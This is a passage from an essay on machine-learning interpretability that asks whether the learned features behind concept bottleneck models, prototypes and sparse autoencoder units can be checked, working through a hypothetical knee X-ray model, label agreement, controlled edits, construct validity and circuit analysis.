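PIP-Net is also supposed to give no prediction when nothing in an image matches its prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek trained versions of it on skin lesions and bone X-rays, then tested them on photographs of birds. The models treated about 65% of the birds as familiar and never withheld a prediction. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the better results in the original PIP-Net paper, so their training may have differed. Still, these models evidently measured similarity quite differently from how a doctor would.

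More recently, researchers have begun to ask people what they see. *Tell me why* (2025) builds prototypes on top of a large pretrained image model. For each prototype, the researchers randomly selected 50 images in which it had influenced the prediction and checked whether they showed the same thing. One prototype matched the description "breast" (of a bird) in 100% of its images, and another matched "human" in 82%. This is better evidence than a single well-chosen picture because it covers ordinary uses of the prototype as well as its best match.

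*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports a radiologist's ratings of the prototypes in a network that classified medical images as benign or malignant. She considered about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable, but only 50% of the benign ones. Benign images may be harder to represent with a patch, since they often lack anything distinctive. However, she rated whether each picture was typical of its class, and a picture can be typical even if the backbone responds to some other property of it.

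*PiPS* (2026) adds prototypes to models that outline the objects in a scene. In a study of 26 people, it got an average rating of 3.15 out of 5 for visual similarity, barely above the neutral score of 3. Participants gave higher ratings, 3.60, for whether they could find the prototype's feature in the new image. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that its prototypes look about 17% more similar to the input than those of the best earlier design, averaged over five datasets. It used two formulas designed to imitate human judgements because a study with people was not feasible. Both results are about whether the pictures look alike, but a network could always display a very similar-looking picture and still base its score on something else in it.

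### Naming the units of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoder units pose a related problem, but their examples are put into words. A language model usually looks at inputs that strongly activate a unit and describes what they have in common. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages per unit. They gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the unit, and asked it to identify the ones that did. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly.

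A name can score high on such a test and still fit poorly, because most units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and its name is wrong for 10% of the active passages and 10% of the inactive ones. Its score is 0.90. But the name fits 90 active passages and 9,990 inactive ones, so a passage that fits the name has less than a 1% chance of activating the unit. If all the errors were missed activations, the name would be much more trustworthy at the same score.

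The choice of examples causes problems even earlier. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that a unit may respond to several kinds of input, and that the description will cover whichever kind dominates the strongest activations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in the sentences that scored highest on one of the model's internal numbers. The annotators found a pattern 80% of the time, and 82% of the time when the researchers instead ranked the sentences along a random direction in the model's internal space. In randomly chosen sentences, they found one only 14% of the time.

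The strongest examples for almost any direction look coherent, apparently because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of a direction tends to contain sentences of one kind. The pattern also changed with the source of the sentences, and three collections of text led to three confident but incompatible descriptions of one of the model's numbers.

Against this background, De Santis and colleagues treat a unit's name only as a hypothesis and train a new feature for the head. They take some care in choosing the name. They show the language model which regions of an image contributed most to the activation, and half of the ten inactive images closely resemble the active ones. An earlier design, DN-CBM, used the units directly in the head and named each one after the text CLIP placed nearest to it. In De Santis and colleagues' model, the original unit only suggests a concept,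 so a mistake in describing it doesn't automatically become a mistake in the explanation.

### Names for units in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether naming scores show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions, had a language model name 100 units from each autoencoder, and tested the names.

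For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Smaller models showed a clearer difference between the two. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained network on noise, giving each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores were close to chance.

Names may score well in the random control network because it still turns the same word into the same starting vector every time, and some of that regularity survives the random calculations that follow. An autoencoder can therefore find a unit that is active mainly on the word "river". A language model will name that unit correctly, and the name will score well. Heap and colleagues found that units in random networks did tend to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features,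 but the naming score didn't reflect this difference.

The experiment undermines the inference that units with a high average score capture what a trained model has learned to compute. It doesn't show that the names are wrong. A correctly named "river" unit is still good for explaining a decision, and it hardly matters whether the network had to learn it. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported a similar view among other interpretability researchers, who thought the results were valid but partly due to the naming procedure.

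Korznikov and colleagues' comparison with partly random autoencoders needs a similar qualification. In one version that nearly matched the fully trained autoencoders, each unit's direction could move some way from its random starting point. When they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate a unit, only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7. Their test with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They mixed 3,200 known features into artificial activations and checked which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%.

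Later studies have looked for better ways to tell trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high naming scores for a randomised language model, GPT-2. But when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, the random network's units did not reappear. They propose this stability as an additional check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's own internal numbers for features, without autoencoders. In three randomised models, its unsupervised search produced one feature from 600 candidates, and that one grouped unrelated words such as "widely" and "installed". The failure to distinguish random networks from trained ones therefore seems specific to particular methods and scores.

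The scores are sensitive to how they are produced. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the collection of text, the random choice of examples, the language model that writes the names and the wording of the names. It found that these choices, rather than differences between the autoencoders, caused most of the variation in scores. A unit's name may therefore look well supported under one procedure and doubtful under another.

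### How far examples can settle a meaning

Suppose the ten films that most strongly activate a sparse autoencoder unit in a knee model all show bone spurs, come from patients over 70, and carry the mark of a portable X-ray machine. "Bone spurs", "old age" and "portable machine" then fit the examples equally well, but a radiologist will naturally think of the spurs. Another hundred strongly activating films won't help tell the three properties apart if they keep occurring together.

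One film of a 50-year-old with spurs and no mark would help more. If the unit is strongly active on it, neither old age nor the mark is necessary. If the unit is inactive, spurs alone are not enough. Films with weak and middling activations are useful too, because the head uses the unit's value for every patient. The ten strongest films don't show what separates a value of 0.3 from one of 0.5. The closely matched inactive images that De Santis and colleagues use also help somewhat, but only if they happen to differ from the active images in the property that matters.

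A prototype comes with only one picture, which leaves even more possible meanings. The car prototypes may be more informative here than the bird prototypes they replaced. If a network matches one sparrow's head to another, the match could depend on the beak, the eye, the markings or the colour. But one of Baniecki and Biecek's prototypes appeared to match a black bird's head to a dark car window, which have little in common except being dark. That pair rules out beaks and feathers as requirements for a match but leaves other possibilities open, and Baniecki and Biecek warn that their own reading of such matches is only a biased approximation of what the model learned.

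## What counts as checking a feature's meaning

If the ten films with the highest scores all show bone spurs, the score may still be responding to something else those films share. A doctor needs a better check before telling a patient "it's because of your bone spurs." Three are available, each more demanding than the last. Label agreement means that the score matches radiologists' judgements on a sample of films. Controlled change means that the score responds correctly when someone alters only the spurs on a film. Known mechanism means that someone understands how the backbone gets from the pixels to the score.

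### Three checks on "bone spurs"

Suppose radiologists grade 10,000 new films to check label agreement, and the rounded score matches their grade every time. If the films are independent and the score's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n films is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So if there are no errors in n films, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 films, that limit is 0.03%, or 300 wrong scores per million.

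This result would justify using the score to find patients with spurs at the hospital that supplied the films. But the bound holds only for films of the same kind. Suppose one film in 10,000 shows the mark of a portable machine but no spurs, and the score is wrong on all such films. A sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the true error rate of 0.01% is well within the bound. At a hospital that uses a portable machine for half its patients, the same score could be wrong for half of the patients without spurs.

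Label agreement also doesn't show what on the film raises the score, and rounding hides leakage. Controlled change addresses the first problem. Someone adds a spur to a film, or erases one, and runs the backbone again. (Overwriting the score itself would bypass the backbone and so wouldn't test it.) If adding a spur raises the score by 0.3, spurs affect the score. But the portable mark might raise it by 0.5, so a proper test also needs edits that leave the spurs alone and change the mark, the brightness or the file format. These edits shouldn't change the score.

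A score that passes the tests with both kinds of edit supports the claim the doctor cares about, that this knee would have scored lower without its spurs. The formula then shows whether the prediction would have changed. These tests don't show how the score responds to changes that nobody tried. An edit can also leave traces, such as a slight blur where a spur used to be, and the backbone may respond to those.

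An engineer who knew how the backbone computes the spur score could predict how it behaves in untested cases, such as on a new type of film. We can do this for the hand-written tree detector because we know it checks for green pixels. The engineer could also correct the feature's name if "bone spurs" is wrong. But if the engineer found that the backbone detects bright, pointed projections at the edge of a bone, a radiologist would still have to say whether all such projections are spurs. Whether a doctor's explanation requires this much knowledge is a separate dispute.

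### Using a feature on new data

Because concept labels are scarce, designers often train concept scores on one collection of pictures and use them on another. Schmalwasser and colleagues borrow a bound from research on transferring models between datasets to estimate how much this can hurt:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½ d̂ + Ω + λ

- J_task is the average absolute gap between the score and the true concept on the data where people will use the model.
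- J_aux is the same gap on the collection that supplied the training labels.
- d̂ is the divergence, which measures how different the two collections are. To estimate it, they train a simple classifier on the backbone's outputs to tell which collection a picture came from. If the classifier is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, d̂ is about 2(1 − 2ε).
- Ω is an allowance for having only a finite sample. It shrinks as the sample grows, and it is larger for more flexible concept layers.
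- λ is the combined error on both collections of the one concept layer that does best on the two together.

Suppose the spur score is off by 0.05 on average at the first hospital, and a classifier trained to tell the two hospitals' films apart is wrong 40% of the time. Then d̂ is 0.4 and, ignoring Ω and λ, the average error at the second hospital is at most 0.05 + 0.4/2 = 0.25. If the classifier is wrong only 5% of the time, the limit is 0.95, which is almost useless for a score between 0 and 1.

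Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible. They assume that a picture would get the same concept label in either collection, and that only the mix of pictures differs. This assumption fails if the two hospitals grade spurs by different standards. Even if it holds, λ can be large when the backbone's outputs contain too little information for any single layer to score spurs well at both hospitals.

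The divergence is still useful because estimating it requires no concept labels from the new data. On the synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, its correlation with the actual change in concept error was above 0.9. A concept layer trained on visually different pictures was 98% accurate on those and 77% on the task's pictures. But a high divergence is only a warning, since a classifier could tell two hospitals apart by a logo that has no effect on the spur score.

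Poor label agreement can also be misleading. In one experiment, a concept layer trained on pictures of several objects that all shared the concept fell from 100% accuracy to 70% on single objects. Yet the fixed, correct rule still got 99% of the categories right using the layer's scores. Presumably the scores still ranked the pictures roughly correctly, and only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" had moved.

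### Mistakes in the labels

Agreement with labels is only as reliable as the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues work out when a concept layer can learn the right concept from imperfect labels. Let δ(x) be the label for picture x minus the true value, and let f_j(x) be the backbone's j-th output. For a standard concept layer, training on the flawed labels gives the same result as training on the true ones if the average of δ(x) × f_j(x) is zero for every j. This happens when the labels are right or when their errors are unrelated to anything the backbone detects.

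For example, suppose one backbone output is 1 on films with a portable mark and 0 on the rest, and a labeller makes 20 mistakes among the marked films. If ten are false alarms (δ = 1) and ten are missed spurs (δ = −1), the δ values sum to zero, and the mistakes don't lead training to give the mark extra weight. If all 20 are false alarms, the sum is 20, and training will make the mark count as evidence of spurs.

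Their experiment with the coloured shapes shows how much this matters:

| Source of the training labels | Agreement with the training labels | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 75% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% |

Someone with only the training labels would prefer the features trained with CLIP to those trained on randomly flipped labels, even though the features trained on flipped labels are far more accurate. Random flips don't strictly satisfy the condition above, because a flip can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, so the mistakes depend on the true label. The flips pull the ideal scores from 0 and 1 towards 0.25 and 0.75, but the midpoint stays at 0.5, so rounding still gives the right answer.

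The last row shows another weakness of label agreement. The features trained with Grounding DINO were right 85% of the time, but the fixed rule nearly always failed with them. Each picture shows one shape, one colour and one texture, so a feature can nearly always miss its concept and still be right about the many pictures that lack it. Similarly, if 5% of patients have spurs, a score that is always 0 is 95% accurate.

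Random slips by tired radiologists should therefore do little harm to the spur score, but a shared habit is more dangerous. If radiologists see spurs more readily on films from portable machines, perhaps because those patients tend to be sicker, training will build the habit into the score. The score would then seem accurate when tested against the same radiologists.

### Translating before or after reasoning

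*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability in a way meant to be testable. The definition can be drawn as a square. The top left corner is the model's input and the top right is its output, joined by an arrow for the model's computation. The bottom left corner is the user's description of the input and the bottom right is the user's conclusion, joined by an arrow for the user's own reasoning. An arrow down each side stands for translation from the model's terms into the user's.

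Two routes lead from the top left to the bottom right. In one, the model computes a result, which is then translated, and in the other, the input is translated before the user reasons about it. The model is interpretable for this user if both routes reach the same conclusion for every input, a condition that Barbiero and colleagues call inference equivariance. If they agree only for some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

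In the knee model, the two features have values 0.8 and 0.4. If we compute the score first, we get 0.4, which translates as "severe arthritis". If we translate the features first, we get "clear bone spurs and some joint narrowing", and a doctor who knows the rule also concludes "severe arthritis".

Checking this on raw inputs is hopeless. With D black-or-white pixels there are 2^D possible images, and a complete check needs a table with a row for each. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels already needs about 10³⁰ rows. (Barbiero and colleagues write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't, since the usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰, but nobody could check 10³⁰ rows either.)

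They prove that a bottleneck reduces the cost under three conditions:

1. There are K concepts, fewer than the D inputs, and together they keep the information that matters for the answer.
2. Once the concepts are known, the inputs give no further information about the answer.
3. The translation of each concept and of the answer is sound, meaning that it preserves what the terms apply to.

For yes-or-no concepts, the table then has at most 2^K rows, which is four for the knee model and 1,024 for a model with ten concepts. The theorem also includes the converse, that checking takes fewer than exp(D) steps only if the conditions hold. The converse is less convincing because the proof covers only checks that use a table. A person can verify a linear formula from its weights without listing any rows.

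The count of 2^K also holds only if each concept is either present or absent. A head with a cut-off at 0.94 treats scores of 0.91 and 0.97 differently, although both mean "bone spurs present", so four rows would not describe it.

### Whether soundness assumes the answer

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate soundness with Latin. Translating "red" as "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, while translating it as "unum" (one) is not. For the knee model, translating "A is high" as "bone spurs" is sound only if the films with a high A are the films that show spurs. That is exactly what the doctor wanted to know, which suggests an objection:

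1. The theorem reduces the cost of checking only if the translation is sound.
2. Whether the translation is sound depends on how A varies from film to film, which the formula doesn't show.
3. Checking this for every possible film would bring back the table with 2^D rows.
4. So the theorem makes the rule cheap to check once the features' meanings are known, but does nothing to establish those meanings.

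I think the objection succeeds against anyone who uses the theorem to show that bottleneck models are interpretable. It doesn't make the theorem circular, since soundness is one of its stated conditions. Checking the features separately from the rules is also useful, because once someone has established what the features mean, every rule built on them is easy to check. But Barbiero and colleagues say that people usually find a sound translation by bringing the model's concept scores close to a reference, as concept bottleneck models do with human labels. In practice, then, the complete check of four rows depends on label agreement, which is subject to the 3/n bound and doesn't cover other kinds of film.

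Another example from Barbiero and colleagues shows that both routes can agree while the names are wrong. A model that sorts digits into odd and even has two units with Latin names. The unit called "unum" (one) is active for zeros, and the unit called "nulla" (none) is active for ones. If the translation turns "unum" into "zero" and "nulla" into "one", computing and then translating gives the same answers as translating and then computing, even though the units' names are swapped. They therefore add an alignment step, which either fixes the translation during training or finds one afterwards by testing the units.

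In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call a user's ability to predict the output "essential (but not enough)" and make shared meaning a separate requirement. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) then express that requirement in terms of controlled changes. They define what a word means to a user by the set of transformations that make it apply more strongly. Enlarging an apple, for instance, raises its "size". The model's concept matches the user's if every such transformation also raises the model's score. How much the score rises doesn't matter, since units are a convention.

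This is stricter than it looks, because the set includes transformations that change several things at once. One of them adds a small spur and erases the portable mark. If the spur adds 0.3 to the score and the mark adds 0.5, the score falls by 0.2 when it should have risen, so the feature fails. Nobody can try every transformation, and a tester who never thinks of the mark won't find the problem. But a failed edit, unlike a mismatch with a label, at least indicates what the feature is responding to.

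### Construct validity

Psychologists have faced a similar problem for much longer, since they can't observe a person's anxiety directly to check a questionnaire against it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that comparing a test with a single trusted criterion often fails because the criterion may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. That rating seems a poor reason to overrule a test in which the patient showed no sign of rigidity.

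They propose that a test gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect the trait to other traits and to things people can observe. They imagine a test that correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The high correlations are expected if the test measures anxiety, and the low ones make it fairly safe to reject the idea that it measures academic ambition.

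A network for the spur score might predict that the score rises with age, agrees with what surgeons find, and stays the same when a different machine takes a second film the next day. The score should also be related to severity, but not too closely. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an item on a children's intelligence test that had a correlation of 0.95 with age, because intelligence and age are different. By the same reasoning, a spur score that predicts severity better than the radiologists' spur grades do is probably measuring something besides spurs.

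The network can also give a rough estimate of how much of the score's variation comes from something other than spurs. If real spurs are unrelated to the type of machine, but the score correlates at 0.4 with the portable mark, then at least 0.4², or 16%, of the variation in the score isn't about spurs. Cronbach and Meehl make the same calculation for a creativity test that correlates with arithmetic knowledge. They think the useful question is how far a test measures something, not whether it is "valid".

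They recommend all three kinds of check: correlations, experiments that try to change the trait, and studies of how people arrive at their answers. If students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, for example, a low score means something different. So understanding part of the backbone can support a feature's meaning, even if nobody can follow the whole backbone.

The most important difference from label agreement is that a measure can become more reliable than the standard people first used to judge it. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why they work. Now nobody would reject a thermometer reading because an object felt warmer. A spur score could likewise prove better than the radiologists who supplied its labels if surgery kept confirming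 the score when they disagreed, although label agreement alone would count every such case as an error.

The drawback is that no single result is decisive. When a prediction fails, the fault may be in the test, the theory behind the prediction or the experiment. Even after many successes, Cronbach and Meehl write, the interpretation is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". The work is also easy to skip. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows whether many popular psychological measures are valid. Checking a model with hundreds of concepts this way would require a network for each concept.

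### Features that match no human concept

A feature may track something real that nobody has a word for. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, contrasts this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his trainer. Networks that rely on shortcuts resemble Hans. Boge worries about an "actually smart" network, one that succeeds by using features that work well on new data but that people can't recognise.

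Boge attributes the success of such networks to functional concept proxies, parts of the network that play the role a concept plays in human reasoning. The concept can be a familiar one, such as "tree", or one that no person has yet. A part of a network is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as the concept would in all of those tasks but not in at least one task outside the set. His evidence includes an experiment on a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off the units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, which Boge takes as a sign that the network had learned which pixels go together rather than what a bed or a tree is.

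The doctor only needs the score to track spurs, so it matters little whether a network could ever have real concepts. Defining a proxy relative to a set of tasks is more useful. A spur score that works at the hospitals that supplied its training films but fails on portable machines elsewhere is a proxy for the concept of bone spurs only relative to those hospitals' films. A claim about what a feature means should therefore state the kinds of film for which it holds.

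In two of Boge's examples from physics, researchers could identify what a network was using because they already had the concept. One network learned to predict a pendulum's motion using three internal units, of which one tracked the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. Another network learned to recognise simulated collisions that produced a new particle. When researchers removed the particle's mass from the data, the network did no better than guessing. In a second simulation, they also had to remove the scattering angles to get the same result. Both methods require a list of candidate properties. Without the concept of damping, physicists would have found a unit that varied in a regular way but could not have said what it tracked.

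If the knee model's A tracked an unfamiliar texture in the bone, researchers could not test label agreement, because no radiologist would have labelled the texture. They could still use controlled change in reverse, by editing films in many ways and recording which edits move the score. Construct validation would also be possible, because researchers can find how a quantity relates to others before anyone understands it. Boge mentions the Rydberg formula, which described the spacing of spectral lines before physicists had the concepts to explain it, and later influenced Bohr's model of the atom. If A had stable relations with age, pain and later surgery, radiologists might eventually give it its own name. Calling it "bone spurs" in the meantime, because that is the nearest familiar term, would give the patient a false reason.

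## Does checking the features mean interpreting the whole backbone?

The point of a readable head is to spare people the work of understanding the deep network beneath it. There is an argument that it can't, because anyone who sets out to verify what the features mean will end up doing that work anyway:

1. To say that a feature means "bone spurs" is to say how it behaves on every film the model might meet, including films that nobody has taken yet.
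2. Tests cover only a sample of films, whether they compare the score with radiologists' grades or alter the films and watch the score.
3. Only knowledge of how the backbone computes the score justifies a conclusion that goes beyond the sample.
4. A feature at the end of the backbone draws on nearly all of it.
5. So verifying the feature means interpreting the backbone, and the readable head has saved very little.

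Wentworth claims that labelled nodes are as hard to check as neurons, which comes close to the view that checking the features means interpreting the whole backbone. The argument is a problem for every design that takes its features from a backbone, but not for Rudin's rule list, whose features come from court records.

### The sizes of head and backbone

The bird model that Koh and colleagues built makes the conclusion look plausible. It uses 112 concepts, such as wing colour, to sort birds into 200 species. Its head is a single linear layer with 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, plus a constant for each species. Its backbone is Inception-v3, an image network that has about 22 million parameters once its original output layer is removed. If every parameter took the same effort to understand, the head would account for about 0.1% of the work.

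Some parameters take more effort to understand than others, though. The rule "replace x with 3.9 × x × (1 − x)" has only one parameter, yet after a few dozen repetitions, starting values that differ in the third decimal place lead to unrelated results that nobody can predict without doing the arithmetic. A table of a million postcodes and their towns contains far more numbers and is easy to understand. In an image network, the parameter count can understate or overstate the effort needed. Inception-v3 applies the same small sets of weights at many positions in a photograph, so its 22 million parameters lead to roughly 5 billion multiplications per image. But a family of units that detect the same curve at different angles needs only one explanation.

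The 112 concepts also share most of the backbone, since each score has only 2,048 weights and a constant of its own. Someone who interpreted the shared part once would have finished most of the interpretation needed for every concept, and for any new head added later. That makes the job less hopeless for the bird model than it sounds, but it helps little with the knee formula, where the same effort would cover only two features.

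### Films that nobody has seen

The first premise is right about the label as people normally use it. A hospital that buys the knee model wants "bone spurs" to still mean bone spurs next year. But a doctor explaining one decision only needs to know that this knee would have scored lower without its spurs, and erasing them from that one X-ray is enough to test this. The test doesn't show how the model behaves at other hospitals, but the doctor's explanation doesn't require that.

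To erase spurs convincingly for every patient, a hospital would probably need a second deep network to fill in what the bone would have looked like without them. Somebody would then have to check that this network removes only the spurs, which raises the original problem again for a different network.

Tests cover only a sample, but the 3/n bound already extends the result to unseen films of the same kind. So the second premise is a problem only if it means that no sample covers every *kind* of film.

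Even then there is an exception, because a computer can sometimes prove something about infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Suppose a unit computes 2p − q from the brightness of two pixels and replaces negative results with zero. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and q is between 0.1 and 0.3, then the unit's value is between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. A program can carry such ranges forward from layer to layer without anyone having to understand the network. It might prove, for example, that no change in brightness below a certain size can push a patient's bone spur score under 0.6.

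But the ranges usually widen with every layer, so the program may prove very little about a large network. A more basic problem is that someone has to state the property in terms of pixels. "All films that show a bone spur" isn't a range of brightness values, and if someone could describe those films that way, they could use the description to detect bone spurs without the backbone.

### Thermometers and track records

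The argument depends mostly on the claim that only knowledge of the computation justifies generalizing beyond the sample. The history of instruments seems to refute that claim. People used and calibrated thermometers for about two centuries while many physicists still believed that heat was a weightless fluid.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer using hardly any theory of heat. He reasoned that if thermometers of one type all measure a single quantity, they should agree at every temperature, not only at the points used to set their scales. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed much better, so he preferred air.

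Engineers could test the bone spur score the same way, by training it several times, from different random starting points and with different backbones, and looking for films on which the versions disagree. This needs no labels, so it works on films from a new hospital. But it can't rule out that all the versions have learned to respond to the mark of a portable machine. Regnault's test had the same limit, since it could show that a group of instruments measured one thing consistently but not that the thing was temperature.

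The philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a general position of this kind in *Grounds for Trust*, which they call computational reliabilism. Their subject is computer simulation in science, where nobody can follow all the steps between the equations and the result. They argue that a scientist may still be justified in believing the result if the process that produced it reliably gives correct ones. The evidence for reliability comes from four sources:

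- checks that the program solves its equations properly and that its results match measurements
- agreement between different models of the same thing
- the method's history of successes and failures
- the judgement of experts who know the field

None of this requires anyone to follow the backbone's calculation. By this standard, a bone spur score that had worked for years in dozens of hospitals would deserve a good deal of trust, even without anyone interpreting the backbone.

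In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) doubt that a track record can establish so much. They imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. They argue that it really detects some structural property S of the pixels, probably one that no human mind could grasp. All we know about S is that most of the positive training photographs had it and most of the negative ones didn't. That gives us no reason to expect S and stop signs to go together in new photographs. Adversarial changes, such as a few bits of coloured tape that wouldn't confuse a driver, can leave a photograph of a stop sign without S.

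This argument proves too much, because it would also show that a mercury thermometer doesn't detect temperature. The thermometer responds directly to how far the mercury has expanded relative to the glass, but it still detects temperature because temperature causes the expansion. Stop signs likewise cause photographs to have S. Cappelen and Dever treat the link between S and the blinking as an alternative to the link between signs and blinking, but it could be the second step in that link. Success on new photographs from the same source isn't a coincidence either, since those photographs gave S many chances to fail.

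The objection is much stronger when the photographs are of a new kind, because a learned feature then differs from an instrument such as a thermometer. A mercury column is affected by only a few things, chiefly the temperature, the pressure on the bulb and the type of glass, and a physicist can vary each in turn. Inception-v3 receives 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, and any combination of them might matter. Mercury also expands smoothly, so a thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will be about right at 25. The network lacks this smoothness, since a change too faint to see can greatly alter its answer.

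The feature's origin makes the problem worse. Training selects for fit to the labels in one collection of films, and a shortcut that works throughout that collection fits them as well as the intended property does. Regnault, by contrast, chose between materials by looking for conditions in which they failed. Cappelen and Dever note that two networks trained on the same data can draw slightly different distinctions among new cases, the kind of disagreement that made Regnault give up on mercury.

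Durán and Formanek's simulations also have an advantage over the backbone. Scientists wrote down the equations of a weather model before anyone ran it, so a programmer can check whether the code solves them. There are no equations for "bone spur", so the backbone can't be checked this way. The other sources of evidence are still available, but the history of successes covers only the kinds of film the score has already been used on.

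So the third premise is false as stated, because track records, comparisons between versions and controlled edits all justify some conclusions about unseen films. We can still make the weaker claim that knowing how the score arises is the best basis for predicting the score on a kind of film that nobody has tried.

Even that knowledge can be easy to get. Suppose the portable machine prints its mark in the corner of the film, and engineers crop every film to the joint before the backbone receives it. They then know, without interpreting any units, that the mark can't affect the score on any film. Films from portable machines may also differ in contrast, which cropping won't remove. Still, engineers can know something about the computation that holds for all inputs without having a full account of it.

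### Circuits behind single features

Nearly every parameter in the backbone can influence the bone spur score, but most of these influences may be negligible. Someone may therefore not have to understand nearly all of the parameters to know what the score means.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a well-known example from InceptionV1, an earlier relative of the bird model's backbone. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cars. It gets much of its input from three units in the previous layer, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights show that windows raise the car unit's value near the top of the region it covers and lower it near the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. This description involves only three of the hundreds of units in the previous layer.

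Researchers can now do something similar with language models. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which internal features contributed to one output and how they influenced each other. Anthropic published such graphs for its model Claude in 2025. When Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these led to "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

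These circuits are small, but finding them took a lot of work. Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and that even on such short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The method's developers felt it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that many of a model's parts do little at any one moment. It describes the neurons of language models as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. One experiment used a model that selects some of its parts to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts and set the rest to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

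That figure comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) used the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token, so reading them all would take more work.

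Another problem with using such results against the fourth premise is that they show a small part of the network suffices for one input at a time, and the next input may use a different part. Suppose each film needs a random 20% of the backbone's units. After ten films, 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the units will have been needed at least once. The units needed for real films overlap far more, since all the films show knees, but the share needed at least once still grows with the variety of films. A small circuit may therefore explain one patient's score without explaining what the score means in general.

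An average rise of 2.9% could also hide large errors on a few unusual inputs. If only one film in 10,000 has a portable mark and no spurs, deleting the units that respond to the mark would hardly change the average, even though the doctor needs to know about those units.

However, a feature can draw on many units and still be readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. If X-ray backbones are similar, the fourth premise could be true and the work it implies could be tedious but possible.

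### Where the explanation of a feature stops

The account of the car unit relies on other units that respond to "windows" and "wheels". Researchers named those units by looking at pictures, just as they named the car unit. If we must know the mechanism behind the car unit before trusting its name, then we must also know the mechanism behind the wheel units, and behind the units that feed into them. The same applies to the Texas features in an attribution graph, which researchers named by looking at examples.

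This is a problem for the argument as well as for its critics. Anyone who accepts the car circuit based on sample pictures of wheels has conceded that a sample can sometimes justify a conclusion about unseen inputs. They might as well use samples to check the bone spur score directly.

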